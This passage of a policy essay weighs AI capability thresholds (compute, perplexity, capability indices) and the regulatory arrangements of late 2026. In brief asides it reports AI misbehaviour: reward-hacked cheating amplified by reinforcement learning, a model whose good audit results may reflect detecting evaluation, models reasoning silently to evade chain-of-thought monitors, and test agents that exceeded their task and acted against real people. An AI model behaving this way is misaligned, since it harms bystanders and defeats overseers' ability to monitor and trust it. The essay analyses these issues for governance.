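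On December 4, four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave critics of the American threshold their best evidence so far. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some used far fewer. He also said that outsiders overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. Developers normally keep these figures secret, so outsiders can't check the claim or compare it with other companies' models.

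The disclosure doesn't cover every Claude model. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations. But Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, so the models below the threshold are below it even with that training counted, and they are not frontier models under the definition in the two state laws.

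Efficiency gains make any fixed threshold weaker over time. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and less than 10^25 in three. Lowering the American threshold to the European one would offset a little over two years of these gains. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A limit on a single training run doesn't count most of that additional compute.

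Training compute also leaves out the compute that a model uses after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected early on that frontier AI laws largely assume that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. For example, Mythos Preview needed at least 30 million tokens to finish the 32-step network attack, and none of those tokens count as training.

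The consequences extend beyond domestic law to international agreements, and backslashN worries about plans that would monitor only large groups of chips. The argument in one such plan was that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because anyone with enough chips to exploit them would be under supervision. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, some people could exploit those algorithms with too few chips to be monitored.

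McCandlish wants to keep compute thresholds, but he also wants regulators to consider a model's abilities and how fast AI is accelerating research. He expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also said that relying on a 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice to use compute only as a first filter.

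### What perplexity measures

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model learned to predict tokens in the first stage.

To calculate it, testers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

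loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its loss, also called log-perplexity, is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4, or 1.04, and its perplexity is 2.83. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

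### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for the first time and asked other developers to adopt the measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text. If so, the best way to track AI progress is to measure how well models predict text.

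Pachocki also had a practical reason for using perplexity, because benchmarks saturate quickly while perplexity has stayed the same measure for years. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the approximate losses and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities below come from applying the formula to those losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
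|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

The last row accounts for some of the urgency. Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, possibly as early as 2027. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects nobody is testing for them.

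OpenAI may be close to that range. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Another improvement of the same size would lower the loss to 0.703.

Pachocki therefore proposes that developers commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. He also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to test them and challenge each other's safety cases.

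Evidence supports the choice of milestone. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing anything down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects other evidence for the same relationship. If a model can plan a data theft silently, a monitor that reads its written reasoning sees less evidence of the plan. The strongest reason to base a limit on perplexity in particular is that it falls as this safeguard, which developers rely on now, weakens.

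Pachocki acknowledges several problems:

- Each company measures loss on its own data. OpenAI uses its internal source code, so its figures can't be set beside another company's.
- A loss figure doesn't show which tasks a model can do.
- Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go, and near the minimum a tiny improvement might correspond to a large jump in ability.

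The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text, but he doubts that this explains the shape and still values the data.

### A limit without a number

Neither Pachocki nor OpenAI's leaders, who took up the idea eight days later, said where the first limit should be. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one.

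The essay recommends perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the essay doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

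The missing number is a serious gap that negotiators cannot simply fill in. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The ransomware calculation converted a tolerable amount of damage into a break-in rate. No one can yet convert tolerable damage into a perplexity limit, because no one knows how much damage a model with a loss of 0.70 would cause, or whether 0.72 would be much safer. A limit could still be worthwhile as a precaution, but developers would have to pick it by judgment.

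### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it.

His main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

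| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The difference comes from later training, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

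The relationship between loss and the index can also change. METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, but that the index has not accelerated comparably.

These figures are a strong case against a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, since he named the same problem and asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Loss is still relevant to ability. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Anthropic's best internal model in November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3.

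### How a developer could look worse on purpose

Developers normally want a low pretraining loss, but a limit on how low it could be would give them a reason to report a higher one. Kaplan describes several ways to raise it without weakening the finished product. A company could change how it adjusts the model at the end of pretraining, train for a goal besides predicting the next token, or measure the loss on text whose format doesn't match the training data. None of these methods would require lying, and customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for low pretraining loss.

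Under this formula, changing a model's predictions for a few tokens can make it appear less advanced. If a model with a loss of 0.70 gave one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one in two, its loss would rise by 0.13 to 0.83, and it would appear less advanced than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the affected token were an odd formatting mark in the test text, for example, the developer could correct these predictions in later training.

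Kaplan argues that a general capability index is harder to manipulate because a company would have to make its product worse or misreport its results, and an auditor could catch misreporting. This seems too optimistic, since a company can also lower its score by giving the model fewer tokens or a poor harness, without changing the product. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though he agrees that a company could easily sabotage its result on a known set of text. With either measure, an outsider would need to run the test and choose the conditions.

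### The push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit stopped developers from improving pretraining, they could take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and put them through much more reinforcement learning. They could even move some ordinary next-token prediction into this later stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

Kaplan thinks this route is more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success in practice tasks, and Anthropic uses thousands of them. If one task accidentally rewards cheating, intensive training makes the cheating worse. He links some recent alignment failures to such tasks. Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which a lower score means less misbehavior, on four models that entered later training at about the same time. Scores fell as the size and strength of the pretrained model increased, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku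 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved well partly because it detected that it was being audited.

OpenAI's study of written reasoning supports both sides. Stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which favors a limit on pretraining. But reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write, so more of it could also weaken monitoring. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretraining carries the first risk, but replies that developers can build better monitors from stronger pretrained models. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether monitoring would benefit overall from a limit on pretraining, which would reduce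 unwritten reasoning but increase models' control over what they write.

### Why the two curves have different heights

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that readers can compare only the shapes of different companies' loss curves, because each company uses its own data and units. The published losses of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore don't mean that Fable predicts text three times as well.

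Even on identical text, the figures could differ because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a short sentence a total probability of one in eight. One divides it into three tokens and the other into six. Both have a total loss of −ln(1/8), or 2.08, but the loss per token is 2.08 ÷ 3, or 0.69, for the first model and 2.08 ÷ 6, or 0.35, for the second. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic look much closer to the limit.

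Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this part of the problem. The companies would also need a shared set of text that none of their models had been trained on, and an independent body would have to keep it secret and replace it regularly. A perplexity limit would then need much of the upkeep that makes benchmarks expensive.

### What Anthropic would track instead

Mowshowitz complained on November 30 that Anthropic preferred tests of ability but had named no concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan replied that he would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain.

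Anthropic has begun to publish some of these measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan also relies on two arrangements to make the measures credible. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', and OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised this. Companies would also wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI capabilities research, to leave time for tests.

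The index puts models from different companies on one scale, which loss cannot do at present. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. That difference alone might explain the three-point gap. To turn any of these measures into a limit, developers would still have to choose a number, as they would with perplexity.

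### How much a cap would slow progress

If developers stopped improving pretraining, later training would still make models more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly this would happen, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each pretrained model's perplexity on the same text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date.

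At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress without better pretraining was therefore 52 percent as fast (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). The result changed little whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other text, which partly addresses the complaint that OpenAI measured its loss only on code.

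If this result held for the leading companies, a gain in ability that would otherwise take one year would take at most about 1.9 years under a perplexity cap (1.3 to 2.9 years across the interval). The delay could well be shorter, because companies under a cap would move researchers and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, whereas the developers in Ivanov's sample were free to improve both. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

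Halving the speed of progress might still give researchers valuable time to develop better monitoring, but models exactly at the perplexity limit would become more dangerous each year while still complying. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that developers could also keep discovering better pretraining methods during the cap and save them for later. He would rather restrict computing power or delay the use of new models. If the cap were lifted, or someone stole the methods, several years of improvements could arrive in a single model.

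## Agreements, laws and standards bodies

Any common limit, whether on perplexity or on hacking skill, needs someone to choose the number, someone to check it and a consequence for exceeding it. Since 2024, governments and companies have tried several ways to provide these. No published arrangement now in force sets a number for tolerable risk or for a dangerous capability, although several use numbers for other purposes, such as the compute thresholds that determine which models a law covers.

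| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company | Each company | Nothing formal |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Each company | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Each company | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord (2026) | Each company | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | Nothing formal |
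| UK best-practice plan (2026) | No threshold yet | Nobody | Nothing |
| Industry standards body (under discussion) | The body | The body | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | No binding federal standard | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (pending) | Federal regulator | Independent organizations | No approval to release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Federal regulator | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block release |

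### What Seoul asked for

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk from their models would be "intolerable" unless reduced. They also promised to publish a plan for staying below that point by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below it. Each company was to choose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate. The commitments did not provide for inspections or penalties.

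Four more companies later signed the promise made in Seoul. In December 2025, METR counted 12 published policies, so about two fifths of the signatories had no policy in METR's count. An early version of METR's comparison covered only three policies, and the Seoul promise probably explains much of the increase.

The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but their 12 policies mostly define dangerous capabilities instead. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies rarely explain how much harm they would accept. A company could also keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

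### Risk tiers in the European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

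Under that chapter, a company must define risk tiers for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It must define each tier by measurable model capabilities, and may add other criteria, such as an estimate of harm. At least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached.

The company then writes acceptance criteria, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These must include a safety margin for testing errors and for safeguards that work less well than expected. The ransomware developer, for instance, might place a tier at a break-in rate of 75 percent. If its tests gave 70 percent with a possible error of eight points, it should apply the margin and treat the model as having reached the tier. A company may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it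 finds the risks acceptable.

The Code covers more of the steps from harm to decision than anything else in force. But each company still writes its own tiers and acceptance criteria, so two companies could follow the Code and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, as they can with their existing cyber thresholds.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could impose fines only from August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. A fine can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

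The AI Office could gradually create a common minimum by using this power to reject criteria that it considers too lax. If it only checks that companies have written criteria and followed them, thresholds will differ from one developer to another.

### California penalizes broken promises

SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks but sets no minimum safety standard for all of them, so a careful company with a strict framework can be in a worse legal position than a careless one with a weak framework.

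Suppose two companies each have a model that helps criminals break into 75 percent of company networks. The first company's framework requires strong safeguards at 50 percent, and the second's at 90 percent. If both release their models without those safeguards, only the first has broken its framework, although both releases are equally dangerous.

The penalty is also small for a large developer, since a single fine of up to $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. The largest European fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million.

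The reporting duties may matter more. California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours and sets up a state office to oversee developers. Both laws, like the European Code, cover models that a company uses only internally, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

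*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence. Governments that act too early could lock in rules that don't work, but if they act too late they could leave people exposed. SB 53 lets AI companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and publish their reasons. Officials can then verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

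This approach can work only if the frameworks contain something to verify. According to Singer and colleagues, the choices California still has to make include how detailed a framework must be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. For thresholds, the level of detail matters most. An official can check whether a company restricted a model that solved half of a given set of tasks, but can hardly prove that a model helped someone "significantly". If California accepts vague frameworks, it will get little of the evidence that justified letting companies set their own thresholds. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends that the state strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

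### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

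Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
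4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord specifies who monitors whom, but not what counts as too dangerous. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company's monitoring works perfectly even as the company releases a model that most experts would have held back.

The accord also creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation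 but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed in December that each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. They can therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards to audit against, and they have set no date for the auditors to finish.

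Alongside this voluntary accord, the administration has been influencing individual model releases. Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June, and *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials were negotiating release standards in July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it contained a threshold.

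### A regulator modelled on finance

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American-led organization similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them.

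Such a body could suit AI fairly well. It could replace a saturated benchmark in weeks, without waiting for a legislature, and could pay enough to compete for technical staff. If every leading developer belonged to it, it could also apply the same threshold to all of them.

But American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. By contrast, an AI company that failed a test could leave a voluntary body. The body's members would also have an incentive to agree on a threshold that none of their current products crosses.

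Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as measurement standards and a duty to fix what the tests find. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organizations including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They also want mandatory independent audits.

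### British best practice

Britain has no law on frontier AI, but its AISI is one of the most experienced government testers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which AISI published on October 12, 2026, explains that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI plans to work out better practices with developers and others. It is not seeking to mandate anything, but the results could later inform formal technical standards.

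That is a sensible role for a scientific body, but it leaves the most important decision, which risks society should accept, to someone else. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of Parliament, identifies ten gaps in the country's approach. The first is that it defines neither acceptable harm nor risk thresholds. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

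The other gaps would remain even if Parliament set a number for intolerable risk. AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or that a company will act if AISI's assessment differs from its own. The committee lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap, and Britain has no frontier AI law under which to stop a model that exceeded the limit.

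### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organizations to verify developers' practices and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not by itself give companies a common threshold. OpenAI backed an earlier, bipartisan version in September.

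Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing has an advantage over a standard that nobody applies, because someone has to decide whether each model can be released. But a licensing requirement doesn't establish the criteria for that decision, and unless the regulator published its criteria, it could approve one model and refuse a similar one.

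The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a common threshold. Models would have to meet safety standards that the government regulator would set later, and government evaluators inside the companies would test the models before internal or external use. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

SAFE is also the first bill to address the pace of AI research directly. It would let the regulator require companies to specify and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. But companies would specify the bounds, so they might again be the first to propose a number.

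Amodei wants legislation to include a similar speed limit, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and rules on pacing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

### Too few auditors

Most of these plans depend on independent auditors, who are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

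The proposal, published in January, sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly examines particular systems. This was the highest level auditors had reached when the proposal appeared. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and looks at the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An auditor hired under the White House accord this December could therefore find many faults, but could not guarantee that the company had hidden nothing important.

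Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit, which often pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. Such moves are a practical problem because the pool of experts is small. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, like the American body that oversees accounting firms.

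Some of the authors work for organizations that evaluate models and could gain from more demand for audits. This makes their unflattering estimate of what auditors can do today more credible.

An in-house audit team could start sooner. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that keeping the work inside a company reduces the risk of leaks but raises more doubts about independence than hiring outsiders. Giving any auditor more technical information improves the audit but also increases the security risk.

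### Dangerous and secret tests

Testing for the most dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its work until around the end of September, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

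If a law had required every model to pass one government laboratory's tests, officials would have had to delay every release during that pause or waive the most important test. A common threshold therefore needs more than one laboratory able to apply it, which is hard to arrange when few have the staff and security.

Governments have good reasons to hide test questions that draw on weapons research or intelligence. But a company can't dispute a result if it doesn't know what went wrong, and the public can't judge a threshold it hasn't seen. Officials could publish the threshold, the type of test and the required safeguards while keeping the questions secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for audits, with a summary for the public and the full report for the board and, in some cases, regulators.

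### Competitors at home and abroad

Companies have repeatedly cited rivals as a reason not to bind themselves, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied promise to pause.

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, because when recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to set the example, and that its best practices are still inadequate. Recruits and customers can reward a visible practice, such as publishing test results. They are less likely to reward a company for delaying a product they wanted, so a threshold that stops releases probably needs to bind every company.

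National law can't bind every developer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, so criminals could switch to a Chinese model if American companies added strong safeguards.

The existing institutions don't include both the United States and China. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of government testers that completed its first guidance in July. Its ten members include the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. METR lists 12 companies with policies, none of them Chinese, although Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments.

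Industry proposals differ on how to deal with this. In September, Elon Musk suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for linked national and international standards with common measurements, and argued that the United States should lead. Cross-testing would give each side direct evidence about the other's models, but companies would have to show their newest products to rivals in a country their own government distrusts.

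China is a stronger argument against relying on domestic thresholds alone than against having them. A threshold in American law would still cover the American models among the most capable in the world, and Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Common measurements might also be easier to negotiate than common limits. American and Chinese laboratories could agree on how to run a network attack test without agreeing on the score at which to stop a release.

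### The case for waiting

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as "relatively immature". On this view, governments should improve the tests before setting thresholds, because a bad threshold can do lasting damage. Companies would optimize for it, officials would defend it, and the public might assume that any model below it was safe.

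Safety thresholds written into law can become outdated quickly, and repealing a statute takes far longer than retiring a benchmark. A Cybench score written into law in early 2025 would have been useless as a threshold about a year later, and the American compute threshold already does not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Waiting could also produce better evidence from the repeated laboratory trials that METR wants and from incident reports under SB 53, which might show how often models cause damage.

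However, companies will keep releasing models in the meantime, so waiting for better tests leaves release decisions to people who profit from releases and who will be using the same immature tests. Better measurement also can't determine how much harm is tolerable, and good evidence about catastrophes may arrive only after one has happened.

### Provisional thresholds

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says AI has no "common measuring stick", whereas the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. It calls for government agencies to write similar levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to test them against real incidents.

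Six months is enough time to write levels but not to validate them. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because an inspector can weigh the radioactive material in a building, while an AI evaluator has to infer a model's abilities from tests. The agencies would rely on judgment, much as the companies do now, but they would apply the same judgment to every company and would have no product to sell.

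The risk of locking in a bad threshold depends largely on where a government sets it. A statute could define the tolerable level of harm and the duty to act, and let a regulator choose the test and the score. Those choices could expire after six or twelve months unless the regulator renewed them using current evidence. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold.

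An error in setting a provisional threshold would also do less harm if crossing it only added protections, such as vetted access and live monitoring for any model that completed the 32-step network attack. A threshold that was too strict would then mainly delay wider access. If it was too lenient, the developer's own framework and any other legal duties would still apply, provided that the law didn't treat staying below the threshold as proof of safety.

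Congress's timetable may matter as much as its choice of threshold. Under SAFE, the government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In about five months, leading models went from completing an average of a third of the steps in that network attack to finishing it. A provisional rule that uses existing tests could apply during those 18 months.
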